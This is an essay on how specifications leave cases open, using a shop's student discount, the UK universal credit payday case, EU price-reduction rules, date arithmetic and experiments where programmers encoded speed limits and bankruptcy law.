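The Gilded Rose comes with a working program, which already fills in the blank row for overdue brie. The program adds 2 a day to the brie's quality, although Wayne, who analysed this gap closely, says it adds 1. The code in Sourcery's *Refactoring the Gilded Rose kata* (2019) adds 1 to the quality of brie, then another 1 if the sell-by date has passed. In *The Gilded Rose Kata from a Gherkin Perspective*, Pugh ran tests against the original code and lists the same gain of 2. A programmer who must keep the program's existing behaviour has to preserve the 2 without knowing whether the innkeeper ever wanted it.

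Ron Jeffries, in *Gilded Rose 3*, found the gap for overdue conjured items while working through the exercise. His code took 2 a day off every conjured item, including overdue ones, before he noticed that there was anything to decide. When one of his tests failed, he remembered that ordinary items lose quality faster after their sell-by date, and he wondered whether an overdue conjured item should lose 4. "We really need to ask Allison," he wrote, meaning the innkeeper, and then he decided on 4 for her.

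## What happens to the rule when time passes?

So far we have assumed that nobody graduates, nobody returns anything and the owner never edits her rule. In a real shop all of these happen, sometimes after a student places an order but before the shop charges her card. The owner's sentence has no dates in it, so the programmer has to decide which moment each part refers to.

Four kinds of change matter. A customer's status changes when she leaves university. The rule changes when the owner edits it. Orders change when customers cancel, return or exchange things. And the shop can learn something new about the past, for example that a customer who seemed to be a student last month had already left university.

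### One order, three prices

Suppose a student called Ruth buys a coat and a pair of shoes shortly before she leaves university.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 February | Ruth orders an £80 coat and £40 shoes, and the checkout quotes £96 |
| 28 February | Ruth stops being a student |
| 1 March | The owner cuts the discount from 20% to 10% |
| 2 March | The shop ships the goods and charges Ruth's card |
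| 10 March | Ruth returns the shoes |

What she pays on 2 March depends on the reference dates, the dates on which the program tests each condition. Both the word "students" and the rate need a reference date.

| Ruth's status tested at | Rate taken from | Ruth pays |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Order | £96 |
| Order | Shipping | £108 |
| Shipping | Either date | £120 |

Ruth would argue for £96, because the checkout quoted it to her. The owner could reply that the shop makes the sale when it ships the goods, and that by then Ruth was an ordinary customer. The £108 price is harder to defend because it mixes the two dates, but a programmer could easily write a program that charges it. When Ruth orders, the program might save a note that she is a student but leave the rate on a settings page for the owner to edit. On 2 March it would combine the note with the new rate and charge £108. A program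 that saved the quoted total would charge £96, and one that saved only the basket and checked everything again would charge £120. The programmer may therefore settle the price when he decides what to store, before he has thought about dates.

The £100 threshold needs a reference date too. If the owner reduces the coat to £50 on 1 March, the goods total £120 at order and £90 at shipping. If the program could test each of *n* conditions on any of *k* dates, there are *kⁿ* combinations. Three conditions and two dates give eight, although several of them may produce the same price.

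An order may also have more than one shipping date. Suppose the warehouse sends the shoes on 27 February and the coat on 2 March, and the program tests Ruth's status as each parcel leaves. She pays £32 for the shoes and £80 for the coat, or £112 in total. She would have paid £96 if the warehouse had sent the coat a few days earlier.

### Returns and exchanges

Suppose the shop charged Ruth £96. When she returns the shoes, the shop can choose from the same three refunds as in the first section: the £32 she paid for them, their £40 list price, or £16, which leaves her paying the full £80 for the coat.

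The owner may prefer a £16 refund because the other refunds would let students get around the threshold. A student who wants only the £80 coat could add the shoes, get the discount and then return the shoes. She would pay £64 for the coat after a £32 refund, or £56 after a £40 refund.

The date adds a fourth possibility. A program that calculates refunds from the current discount rate would take 10% off the shoes and refund £36, although the shop never gave Ruth a 10% discount. The programmer can avoid this by saving each item's price with the order, as long as he thinks of it before the first sale.

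Exchanges are harder still. If Ruth wants the same shoes one size larger, the shop could treat the exchange as part of her February order and charge nothing. But many programs have no separate way to handle an exchange, so staff enter it as a return followed by a new order. The new order is for £40, so it gets no discount even if Ruth is still a student. The larger size then costs her another £8 if the shop gives a proportional refund of £32, or £24 if it refunds £16.

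### Old customers and new rules

On 1 March the owner's sentence became "Students get 10% off orders over £100." Neither the old sentence nor the new one covers orders that the shop has accepted but not yet shipped. The owner needs a transition rule to specify which cases fall under the old version and which fall under the new.

She could keep the old rate for every order placed before 1 March, which would give Ruth her £96. She could also let existing customers keep the old rate for future orders, a practice often called grandfathering. This avoids annoying loyal customers, but she has to define who counts as an existing customer. A student might have opened an account in January without buying anything, or bought something years ago as a schoolgirl. The owner also has to decide whether a student who comes back after a year out gets 20% again or gets 10%.

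If she doesn't specify a transition rule, the program still has one. When the rate is on a settings page, her edit affects every price the program calculates afterward, including prices for orders already in the warehouse.

Lawmakers often state transition rules explicitly. *The Universal Credit (Exceptions to the Requirement not to be receiving Education)* (2020), a set of British regulations reproduced by vLex, came into force on 5 August and does not apply to claims made before that date. Someone who claimed in July therefore stays under the old rules however long the claim lasts.

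The same questions come up every month with a subscription, and billing software requires the seller to answer some of them. In Stripe, for example, a seller who creates a subscription coupon chooses whether it reduces one bill, the bills for a set number of months, or every bill. When a customer changes plan mid-month, the seller can charge her proportionally for the days she spent on each plan or apply the change from the next bill.

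Suppose the shop also sells a £30 monthly coffee subscription and gives students 20% off. Ruth stops being a student after 10 days of a 30-day month. Prorating the discount gives 10 days at 80p and 20 days at £1, or £28. Keeping the discount for the whole month gives £24, and removing it for the whole month gives £30. A seller can choose among these once she knows that Ruth has left university, but the billing software has no record of this unless somebody enters it.

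### What the shop knew at the time

Suppose that on 15 March the service that confirms student status sends a correction saying that Ruth stopped being a student on 31 January, not 28 February. Whether she was a student when she placed her order now depends on whether we mean her actual status or the status in the shop's records. She was not a student, but the records on 20 February showed that she was.

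To answer both questions, a database has to store the date each fact became true and the date somebody recorded it. Database designers call these valid time and transaction time. With both, the shop can work out that Ruth should have paid £120 and explain why it charged £96. If the programmer overwrites the old date with the new one, the £96 looks like a mistake in the checkout. If he ignores the correction, the shop will keep treating her records as if she had been a student in February.

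Even with both dates on record, the owner still has to decide what to do about the missing £24. She would probably let it go, since Ruth may not have known either and asking for the money would lose more goodwill than £24 is worth. She might feel differently about somebody who had claimed the discount for three years after graduating. She would need a policy for such cases, and "Students get 20% off" doesn't include one.

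Governments face the same problem with larger sums. Universal credit is a British benefit for people with low incomes, and the amount falls as earnings rise. Employers report wages to the tax authority, which passes the figures to the Department for Work and Pensions. The Upper Tribunal explains in *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023) that, until November 2020, the regulations generally treated wages as received in the monthly period in which the department got the report. A late report could move a claimant's pay into the wrong month. Under a new paragraph that Osborne quotes in *UC and 'double payment' of wages*, the department may now count a payment reported late in the period in which the worker received it.

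Correcting the record can leave some effects of the original mistake in place. Some people lost their universal credit, made a new claim, which started a new monthly cycle, and then won an appeal against the original decision. In principle, they should have returned to their first cycle. The department found this too complicated, so a regulation added in 2018 lets it keep the new cycle and pay for one short period to fill the gap between the two cycles.

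### One month after 31 January

Suppose the owner wants to help people who have just left university and adds, "You keep the discount for one month after you stop being a student." According to the corrected record, Ruth stopped being a student on 31 January. There is no 31 February, so somebody has to decide when her month ends.

Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, found that common software gives different answers when a calculation lands on 31 February. In a non-leap year, Java's standard date library rounds down to 28 February, the last day of the month. Rounding up instead gives 1 March. The date command on many Linux systems counts three days past 28 February and returns 3 March.

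The difference can change what Ruth pays. If the program tests everything at shipping, on 2 March, she gets the new 10% discount and pays £108 only if her month ends on 3 March. If it ends on 28 February or 1 March, she pays £120. The programmer may have chosen his date library years earlier, for reasons unrelated to students.

The Linux answer is also odd because somebody who left university one day after Ruth would lose the discount two days before she does. That person left on 1 February, so their month ends on 1 March. Rounding consistently up or down avoids this, since a later start then never produces an earlier end.

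Even with consistent rounding, months do not add up like ordinary numbers. Monat and colleagues give the example of adding two months to 31 March. Adding one month at a time and rounding down gives 30 April, then 30 May. Adding both months at once gives 31 May. A programmer who tidies up code by replacing two one-month extensions with a two-month extension could therefore move somebody's deadline by a day without noticing.

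Leap years cause similar trouble over longer periods. Under American tax law, a widow or widower who sells the family home no later than two years after their spouse's death can, on certain conditions, leave up to $500,000 of the gain untaxed instead of $250,000. Suppose the spouse died on 29 February 2004. Java's library ends the two years on 28 February 2006, while the Linux command ends them on 1 March. A sale on 1 March would qualify for the larger sum only under the Linux calculation.

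A lawyer calculating the date by hand would notice the difficulty and look for a precedent, but a program returns a date without flagging it. Some laws specify the rounding. French civil procedure, for example, rounds deadlines down, but other branches of French law may round differently or leave the rounding unspecified. Some legislators avoid the problem by counting a month as 30 days, in which case Ruth's month would end on 2 March.

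Monat and colleagues separate the calculation into two steps so that programmers can see where the choice arises. The first step adds the months and leaves the day alone, which may produce an impossible date such as 31 February. The second step rounds this date up or down, or stops with an error. Their own software stops with an error by default, because they regard choosing how to round as a legal interpretation that a programmer has no authority to make.

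Stopping at every impossible date would interrupt many harmless calculations. If a program only needs to know whether a deadline one month away falls on or before 15 March, it can round 31 February either way and get the same answer. The researchers therefore built a tool that runs the calculation with both kinds of rounding and looks for cases where the results differ. In the first section's terms, the tool distinguishes gaps from free choices, at least for this one kind of decision.

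They tried the tool on a program that calculates French housing benefits, written in Catala, a programming language for law. It found two date calculations where rounding could change the result. The researchers then extracted other calculations by hand and found 16 more, of which ten could go wrong only for dates before 2023. Others tested a claimant's age and could go wrong for people born on 29 February. The researchers chose to round up for these, and were still trying to reach the government agencies to ask what the rule should be. Ron Jeffries had similarly settled the price of overdue goods on the innkeeper's behalf.

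### Two paydays in one month

Danielle Johnson, a single mother who worked in a school kitchen, lost money because of a date problem that could affect people whether or not they were born in a leap year. The High Court heard her case with those of three other working single mothers in *Johnson & Ors v SSWP* (2019). The case then went to the Court of Appeal in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020).

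Universal credit is calculated over monthly assessment periods, counted from the date of the claim. Johnson had applied on 31 August 2017, so her periods ran from the last day of one month to the day before the last day of the next. Her employer paid her at the end of each month, or earlier if the banks were closed. She received her November wages on 30 November and her December wages on 29 December, because the 30th and 31st were a weekend. Both payments fell in the period that began on 30 November, and none fell in the next.

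Claimants with children could earn £192 in each period before their benefit was reduced, and then lost 63p for every further pound. Johnson earned £472 a month. With one payment in each period, she would lose

0.63 × (£472 − £192) = £176.40

each time, or £352.80 over two periods. With both payments in the same period, she would lose

0.63 × (£944 − £192) = £473.76

and nothing in the period after it. The early payday therefore cost her £120.96, because she had no earnings to set against the second £192. In 2018 a claimant with her dates had four periods without wages, and Johnson put her own loss at about £500 a year. The sudden changes in benefit also made it hard to budget. Her payments varied from about £480 to more than £900, and she went overdrawn in the low months.

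The regulation required earned income "in respect of" an assessment period to be "based on the actual amounts received in that period." The department's program added up all the wages reported for the period and subtracted the £192 once. When Johnson asked for a correction, an official replied that the law did not allow one.

The High Court thought it did. The judges pointed out that, under the regulation, earned income was "based on" the amounts received, not necessarily equal to them. They concluded that the department should start from the wages received and adjust the figure when wages plainly belonged to a different month. They thought any other result would be "odd in the extreme".

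The Court of Appeal agreed that the result was odd but rejected this reading. The same words had to cover salesmen with six-monthly bonuses and builders who took some money before a job and the rest when they finished. The reading would have required the department to work out which month each payment belonged to, but the regulation gave no guidance on how to do so, and a computer could not make that judgement for millions of people. The court also found a more ordinary explanation for "based on", which was that other regulations required the department to leave out items such as work expenses. So the program had followed the regulation.

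Johnson won anyway, because the court held that the minister had acted irrationally, and so unlawfully, by refusing to add an exception for such a common and predictable problem. The department had argued that any automatic solution would mean rebuilding its calculator, which would cost at least £7.35 million. Lady Justice Rose did not accept that a program able to deal with every other detail of claimants' lives was unable to recognise two similar payments around a weekend and move one of them.

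The judges found nothing in the department's papers to show that anyone had put this case to the minister when designing the benefit. In January 2012 he had favoured letting people paid monthly choose a period that fitted their payday, which might have prevented the problem, but the department dropped the idea after further work.

One of the department's witnesses seemed to assume that employers would report the contractual payday even when they paid early, as the tax authority's guidance told them to. If employers had done so, December wages due on the 31st would have counted in the next period. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the department's proof relied on an assumption about employers that turned out to be false, and its program still did what the regulation required.

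The two courts also disagreed about where the fault lay. The High Court found that the regulation allowed the right answer and the department had misread it. The Court of Appeal found that the regulation did require the bad result, so the fault was in the regulation itself. An implementer who tried to help Johnson would have been correcting a misreading on the High Court's view, but disobeying the text on the Court of Appeal's.

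The repair applied only from 16 November 2020. From then, the department could move one of two monthly payments into a different period, but the new regulation gave no way of recalculating earlier periods. Osborne, writing for the Child Poverty Action Group, reported that the department planned to move payments by hand and would rely largely on claimants to notice and report the problem.

This mattered to a hospital records assistant whose employer paid her on the last Wednesday of every month. The department decided four times in 2020 that she was entitled to nothing, each time because it had counted two salaries in one period. It argued that the old regulation still governed those periods, since the minister's amendment applied only to later ones. The Upper Tribunal disagreed in 2023, because the Court of Appeal had declared the old method unlawful and the department could not keep using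 it for past periods. The tribunal told the department to decide her benefit again on a lawful basis, but it could not supply the missing rule itself.

### Twenty-three per cent off bananas

A discount also depends on the price it starts from, which may have changed several times in a month. A 2019 amendment to a European directive on price labels addresses this. According to Lexgo's *Price Reduction Announcements* (2024), an advertisement for a price reduction must state the prior price, meaning the lowest price the trader charged during at least the previous 30 days. Counting in days avoids the trouble with months, but the directive left a different question open.

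In October 2022 the German supermarket chain Aldi Süd advertised bananas at 23% off. Aldi had calculated the discount from its most recent price and printed the lowest price of the previous 30 days underneath in small type. That lowest price was the same as the sale price, as Agence Europe notes in *EU Court of Justice clarifies rules for calculating price reduction*. A consumer association sued Aldi.

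The directive clearly required Aldi to show the lowest price, but it was unclear whether Aldi also had to calculate the percentage discount from that price. Aldi said that it could use the most recent price for the calculation and give the lowest price for information. Noerr's *Impact of the CJEU Ruling on Discount Advertising in Europe* explains that neither the European nor the German rules prescribed how a shop should present the prior price. A programmer producing Aldi's leaflets could have followed the text word for word and printed what Aldi printed.

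The court in Düsseldorf referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which announced its answer in *A price reduction announced in an advertisement...* (2024). It ruled that shops must calculate the reduction from the lowest price of the last 30 days. By that measure, the bananas were not reduced. The judges looked to the purpose of the rule, which was to stop shops from misleading customers by "increasing the price charged before announcing a price reduction" (quoted in Euronews, 2024). Showing the lowest price in small print would do little to stop this if shops could still calculate the advertised reduction from a higher price.

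If Ruth's shop sold in the European Union, the ruling would affect the price of the coat. Suppose the owner sold it for £70 in a sale that ended on 10 February, put it back to £80, and then advertised 10% off on 20 February. The ruling requires her to take the 10% off £70, so the coat has to cost £63. Taking it off £80 would give £72, which is more than the coat cost two weeks earlier. The program must therefore keep a history of the shop's prices, because today's price list doesn't contain the £70. If the owner waits until the middle of March to start the offer, the £70 price will be more than 30 days old, and she can sell the coat for £72 and truthfully call it 10% off.

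## What do human implementers do when the specification is silent?

Researchers have given the same rule to many programmers and compared the programs they wrote. In one experiment the rule was a speed limit, which seems to leave even less open to interpretation than our hypothetical shop's student discount, since a car is either above the limit or it isn't.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

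For "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?" (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti fitted a car with a sensor that recorded its speed during an hour-long commute. They asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to automate speed limit enforcement by writing a program that counted violations in the recording and issued mock tickets. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

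The programmers had exact figures for the car's speed and the limit, but they still had to decide what counted as one offence. A driver who speeds for a minute produces a long run of readings above the limit. A program could count each reading as an offence or the whole run as one, and it could treat a long run as more serious than a short one. The programmers also had to decide whether to ignore small excesses, as police officers usually do. On hilly roads the car went over the limit even with its cruise control set to the limit, so a program with no tolerance would fine a driver who was trying to obey.

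Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second and the limit is 50 mph. The car does 52 mph for 40 seconds, drops to 50 for two seconds, and does 51 for another five. Later it does 58 for 15 seconds.

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 50 mph | 60 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 50 mph | 3 |
| The same, but joining stretches less than ten seconds apart | 2 |
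| Each stretch more than 5 mph over the limit | 1 |
| Each stretch more than 10 mph over the limit | 0 |

Most of these questions hardly come up when people enforce the speed limit. An officer with a speed gun measures a passing car and writes one ticket, so nobody has to say how many offences a driver commits in a minute. Lawmakers could safely leave that out of the law until a program replaced the officer.

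Part of the spread came from the researchers' instructions. They divided the programmers into groups and told the first to follow the letter of the law, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). That group would issue more tickets than one that felt free to overlook minor speeding. But a programmer who follows the letter of the law still has to decide whether 40 readings in a row are one offence or 40. Traffic lawyers might also have agreed more than these programmers, who were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, with no legal training.

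Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Nearly all said no, and one said yes provided she could write in an exception for herself. Their answers suggest that a programmer can deliver a reasonable reading of a rule while knowing that he wouldn't want to live under it, though perhaps they would have disliked any automatic enforcement. The researchers thought that someone with the authority to make rules should make these decisions, and Monat and colleagues took a similar view about rounding dates.

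### A bankruptcy law in fifteen versions

The speeding experiment compared finished programs, which show little about whether the programmers knew they were making choices. For *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) recorded people while they worked. They gave 15 teams an excerpt from the American bankruptcy code and asked each to build a small website that would ask users about their debts and predict how the law applied to them.

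Five teams had one programmer, four had two programmers, and six had a programmer and a law student. The programmers were advanced students or recent graduates with some industry experience. Every team had up to five hours and could search the web. The researchers collected more than 100 hours of screen recordings, along with the teams' conversations and a copy of their code every 30 seconds.

Bankruptcy cancels many debts, but the excerpt lists some that survive it, including debts from fraud, family support such as alimony, and certain education debts, unless repaying those education debts would cause "undue hardship." That phrase is vague, and American courts use two competing tests for it, but nobody disputes how the items on the list relate to each other. Courts consider each debt separately, so a woman who owes both child support and student loans must still pay the child support but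 may get the loans cancelled.

Only two of the 15 websites gave complete and correct advice about all three kinds of debt, even though this part was undisputed. Some stopped asking questions as soon as a user reported owing child support, so she would never learn that she might get relief from her loans. Others made the kinds of debt depend on each other, so a user could escape a debt from fraud by enrolling as a student. One programmer asked his partner whether a fraudster really only had to take out a student loan, and the partner replied that it "doesn't seem right. But that seems like what it's saying."

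Lawyers see no gap at this point in the excerpt because they know that courts consider debts one at a time. The programmers didn't know this and had to guess. So whether a specification settles a case depends partly on what its reader already knows. Readers use the same kind of knowledge when they take "students" in the student rule to mean "only students," but nearly everyone has learned that from shopping, while few programmers have experience of bankruptcy court.

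None of the nine teams without a law student recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous. Six asked the user whether repayment would cause her undue hardship, which left a difficult legal question to someone poorly placed to answer it. Two copied a definition from disability law that was written for employers. One programmer left hardship out, so his website treated every student debt as impossible to cancel. Three teams found the test that most courts use, and some of their members highlighted it with the cursor, but none of the teams discussed what it meant or built it into their website.

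These programmers' other behaviour suggests that they saw little to interpret. They spent a median of about seven minutes researching the law, compared with 31 for the law students, and one remarked, "Maybe I'm missing something, but this seems very simple." Still, they may have noticed the problem. The five who worked alone did not have to explain their decisions, and someone might repeat the law's exact words to avoid interpreting them.

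All six teams with a law student recognised the ambiguity. One told users with student debts to consult a lawyer. The other five replaced the courts' tests with stricter ones because they believed a computer needed a clear cutoff. Under the more common test, courts consider, among other things, whether the debtor could keep up a "minimal" standard of living while repaying. Many of the law students replaced this with the federal poverty line, which the researchers put at $30,000 for a household of four. A family of four living on $32,000 would fail the poverty-line test, although many courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not in poverty. Judges have also accepted that a minimal standard of living can include a television or a pet.

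So a team that noticed an open choice didn't always settle it as the courts would. These five teams also erred in the same direction, against the debtor. Escher and colleagues suggest investigating whether this happens whenever people turn a vague law into code.

Sixteen of the 19 programmers were willing to release their website to the public, and 15 would have let court clerks use it to decide real cases. Four of the six law students agreed to public use, but none agreed to use by clerks. The programmers were much happier with their work than those who had automated speed limit enforcement, possibly because it is easier to imagine getting a speeding ticket than going bankrupt.

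The experiment has limits. Most participants were students working for a few hours, and the researchers think the closest real settings are hackathons and small non-profit projects. A company that has improved its tax software for decades may do much better. The teams also could not ask Congress what it meant, whereas the shop's programmer can telephone the owner.

### How much does conversation repair?

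Many programmers would say that gaps in a specification matter less than these experiments suggest, because people on a normal project ask questions, look at early versions and share enough knowledge to guess the rest. If so, an incomplete specification may do little harm as long as those people are competent and available.

The six mixed teams in the bankruptcy experiment are one test of this, since their programmers could talk to a law student throughout. The law students helped their partners see that "undue hardship" needed interpreting. But five of the six websites still gave wrong or incomplete advice to people with several kinds of debt, about the same failure rate as programmers working without a lawyer.

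The law students mostly seem to have understood the law but had trouble explaining it to the programmers. They would explain a rule aloud, hear their partner repeat it incorrectly, and then write it down. Five of the six teams ended up with an outline, a flowchart or something similar, but these documents also had omissions. One outline didn't indicate whether the website should stop or continue after a user answered yes. The law students were now acting as requesters, and they left out cases just as the shop's owner left out returns. In several teams, they gave no instructions for users with more than one kind of debt, so the programmer guessed.

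Once the outline existed, talking became less effective. Some programmers kept following it after their partners had corrected it aloud. When one law student pointed out that the website jumped to the wrong question, the programmer gestured at the outline and replied that any problem must be in the questions, and they changed nothing. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing, where the two might have discovered that they had meant different things.

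The one mixed team that got the structure right talked much more. The law student read out passages from court decisions about particular debtors, and the programmer asked questions that led them to change the design. The law student also learned enough about the code to write his final instructions as a series of if-statements. The other successful team was a pair of programmers who disagreed. One thought the items on the list depended on each other, until his partner looked them up and persuaded him otherwise. Two successes are too few to show what makes a team succeed, but the disagreement seems to have given somebody a reason to check, as the ambiguous phrases did in Ferrari's interviews.

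Commercial projects have more time for conversation. For *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus (2009) had four companies build the same system independently. The client, a Norwegian research laboratory called Simula, wanted a website to keep track of its own studies. It invited bids from 81 companies, received 35, and chose four whose prices differed by up to a factor of six. Each supplied two developers and a project manager. The specification was 11 pages long, and all the companies thought the system was well specified for its size.

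All four companies delivered a working system, and Simula and outside users had been using the systems for two years when the researchers wrote up the study. This supports the view that ordinary gaps do limited harm when the client is available. But Simula's staff had to spend between 85 and 108 hours on each of three companies, and 155 on the fourth, answering questions about the requirements, attending design meetings, and testing and installing the results. Even 85 hours is more than seven hours for each page of the specification.

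The company that took up 155 hours, Company C, also delivered the least reliable system. It had planned few resources for the project and little design work. The extra hours were probably a sign of trouble in this case, though a client may also get many questions from a careful team.

The four systems differed most where the specification gave little guidance. It contained more about ease of use than about reliability or ease of maintenance, and it included a request for an interface similar to Simula's existing website. Scores for ease of use were fairly close, at 113, 86, 84 and 117. The worst system's total for faults, weighted by severity, was about three times that of the best. Only one fault appeared in more than one system. Expert programmers judged two of the systems easy to maintain and two poor. Anda and colleagues suggest that the clearer instructions may have made the systems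 more alike in ease of use, although a sample of four companies is too small to establish this.

Some differences arose from guesses about what the client wanted. Company B took its design method from a textbook, and its system was far more complicated than the job required. The researchers suspect that the company thought Simula expected a textbook method, even though Simula had encouraged it to use whatever method suited the project. Company A had underestimated the work, and its manager was tempted to cancel halfway through. The company finished to its usual standard to protect its reputation, so Simula got a better system than it had paid for.

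However, the study doesn't show how the companies handled cases that nobody discussed. Simula tested each system thoroughly against the specification, so the researchers expected only minor differences in behavior and didn't compare it. If the four systems handled an unmentioned case in four different ways and no user complained, the results would not show it.

### Ways to settle an open choice

When a specification doesn't settle a case, a programmer can ask the requester, copy what the software already does, follow a convention, or build whatever is easiest. He may also settle the case without realizing it. How much Ruth gets back for her £40 shoes may depend on which of these he does.

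| What the programmer does | Ruth's refund |
|---|---|
| Asks the owner, who wants Ruth to pay full price for the coat she keeps | £16 |
| Keeps the shop's old refund code, which returns the list price | £40 |
| Assumes that shops normally refund what the customer paid | £32 |
| Uses the current discount rate because it is already on the settings page | £36 |
| Doesn't think about refunds, so the old code runs | £40 |

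Asking is the only method on the list that gives the programmer new information about what the owner wants. But the programmer has to know that there is something to ask, and the owner has to be available and have an answer. A programmer who knows too little about the subject may also be unable to ask good questions. One programmer in the bankruptcy experiment left the website's questions to his partner because, without any knowledge of law, he didn't "really know how to ask" them.

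Copying existing behaviour works well if somebody chose that behaviour for a good reason. Simula could ask for an interface like its own website because its staff already used that website. The Gilded Rose's rule for overdue brie may have no such reason. The shop's old refund code was correct until the owner introduced a discount.

Conventions are useful because the requester often relies on them too. A programmer who adds a small tolerance to a speed limit is following what the police already do. But programmers can choose the wrong convention, as the two teams did when they took their definition of hardship from disability law. Another programmer looked up "dependents," found the meaning used in tax law, and didn't realise that bankruptcy law defines the word differently. Each search produced an official-looking definition of the right word, so the programmers had no reason to keep looking.

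A choice that most programmers would make independently may still be wrong. Anda and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that gives some evidence of this. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program and let the computer use the majority's answer, hoping that the teams will make different mistakes. In the experiment, 27 students each wrote a version of a small program. More than one version failed on the same input far more often than expected by chance, and in several cases students had made the same logical error. Those were mistakes rather than choices the specification left open, but programmers with the same training may well share assumptions about refunds too, and the owner may not share those assumptions.

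Building whatever is easiest can be sensible when the requester wouldn't care about the difference, but it becomes a problem when it changes how the program affects people. The law students who chose the poverty line knew that courts were more generous. One explained that users wouldn't understand the courts' wording and that "we won't be able to code it." Yet one of the mixed teams avoided the difficulty by sending users to a lawyer, which was also easy to program.

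In Ruth's case, the programmer refunds £40 whether he kept the old code on purpose or never thought about refunds. The owner needs to know which. If he kept the old code on purpose, she can tell him she prefers £16 and he can change it. If he never thought about refunds, he has probably not thought about exchanges either, and she should ask him to check those before the next student wants a larger size.

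## Can a more detailed or formal specification close the gaps?

An obvious way to prevent mistakes like the £40 refund is to write a better specification, either by adding more detail or by replacing the owner's English sentence with mathematics. Between 1969 and 1985, computer scientists tried both on a problem that takes three lines to state.

### Three rules for breaking lines

In 1969 Peter Naur, who later doubted that programmers could write down everything they understood about a program, published a short program with a proof that it was correct. The program arranges text into lines. Its input is a series of words separated by blanks or by newline characters, which start a new line. Bertrand Meyer quotes the task in *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements* (2018). In outline, Naur gave three rules:

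- break lines only where the input has a blank or a newline
- fill each line as far as possible
- never put more than MAXPOS characters on a line, where MAXPOS is a fixed number

Suppose MAXPOS is 10 and the text is "an extraordinary day." The middle word has 13 letters, so it doesn't fit on a line, and the program may not split it. No output satisfies the rules, and Naur didn't specify what the program should do instead.

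John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart pointed this out in 1975. Some computer scientists at the time trusted only proofs, so to show that testing was also worthwhile, they looked for errors in programs that had been proved correct. They found seven in Naur's program, some of them serious, according to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a summary of Meyer's 1985 paper of the same name. Goodenough and Gerhart partly blamed the specification for the errors and wrote a new one, four times as long. It defined words and breaks, and it required the program to stop and set the variable Alarm to TRUE if a word was too long.

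In his paper, Meyer listed seven kinds of defect and found six of them in the new version. David Notkin later gave the same text to his students and asked them to find as many problems as they could. Most of the examples below come from his lecture notes, *CSE503* (1999).

| Defect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Words that add no information | A second statement that the input ends with an end-of-text character |
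| Silence | A feature of the problem that the text doesn't cover | The value of Alarm when there is no error |
| Overspecification | A detail of one solution rather than of the problem | The end-of-text character, which only some computers needed |
| Contradiction | Statements that conflict | The input is a stream of characters in one place and a sequence of words in another |
| Ambiguity | Wording with more than one reading | "The point of error," which could be the end of the last good word or partway through the long one |
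| Forward reference | A term that appears before its definition | "Line" |
| Wishful thinking | A demand that nobody could realistically check | None found, but "students must love the checkout" would be one |

"Silence" here means the same as "omission". Some of the omissions look trivial but affect the result. Goodenough and Gerhart mentioned in passing that a line is what lies between two newlines, but didn't make clear whether a newline counts towards the line's length. If it does, a ten-letter word doesn't fit on a ten-character line.

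Readers can also disagree about what counts as a defect. One commenter on the 2016 summary denied there was a contradiction, because the text says only that the input "can be viewed as" a sequence of words.

Meyer thinks Goodenough and Gerhart's text went wrong because each explanation they added to fill a gap created new possibilities for confusion. The owner would have the same problem as soon as she defined a student as "anyone enrolled on a course at a college or university." She would then have to define "enrolled" and "course", and the pensioner learning Spanish might still reasonably claim to be a student. In industry, Meyer says, the same process leads to documents thousands of pages long that nobody consults.

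His own method was to translate the problem into mathematics and then back into English. The result was half as long as Goodenough and Gerhart's version and twice as long as Naur's. It sets three conditions. The output must match the input, except that each run of blanks and newlines becomes a single blank or newline. Any MAXPOS + 1 characters in a row must include a newline. The output must have as few newlines as possible. If a word is too long, the program prints everything up to the last letter that fits and reports an error. Our example would come out as "an" on one line and "extraordin" on the next.

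Even this version leaves a choice open. Notkin asks how a program should arrange "Who What When" if MAXPOS is 10, since either the first two words or the last two could share a line. He raises this about Goodenough and Gerhart's text, but Meyer's conditions also allow both layouts because each uses one newline. Naur's rule arguably settled the matter, because he wanted each line filled as far as possible and "What" still fits after "Who". Meyer may have been happy to allow either layout, but a reader can't tell from the English text.

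### What a formula settles

Mathematics helped Meyer partly because he could try to prove things about his formulas. A natural one is that every input has an acceptable output. Under Naur's rules that proof fails for long words, so someone attempting it would discover the omission without having thought of long words, which few other methods make possible.

A formula also has only one reading. Let *g* be the price of the goods in pounds, *d* the delivery charge, and *s* whether the customer's account has a confirmed university address. The programmer could write the student rule as

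price = 0.8*g* + *d*, if *s* is true and *g* > 100

price = *g* + *d*, otherwise

The programmer had to choose a meaning for "order" before he could write the formula, so a student with £95 of goods and £6 delivery now pays £101, whatever the owner meant.

Notkin gives an example from a real, critical project where a formal specification would have helped. The specification required the system to send each message through three separate channels and the receiver to accept it by a two-out-of-three vote. It wasn't clear whether the receiver should accept the message after two identical copies or wait for the third. The implementers made it wait for the third copy, but only until a time limit ran out. Anyone writing the rule as a formula would have had to decide openly when the receiver should accept the message.

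Computers can also check formulas for contradictions, without any knowledge of shops. The shop's general terms forbid discounts of more than 10%, so the price must be at least 0.9*g* + *d*. For a student with more than £100 of goods, both rules can hold only if 0.8*g* is at least 0.9*g*, which is impossible.

But a formula can be clear, consistent and wrong. Notkin considers a specification for sorting a list A of N numbers into increasing order:

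A[*i*] ≤ A[*j*] whenever *i* < *j*

This formula looks right, but a program that replaces the list with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to N also satisfies it. Given prices of £40, £12 and £25, the program would return 1, 2, 3. Since the formula doesn't require the output to contain the original numbers, one could prove this useless program correct. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the formula with what people want from sorting, which isn't written in the formula.

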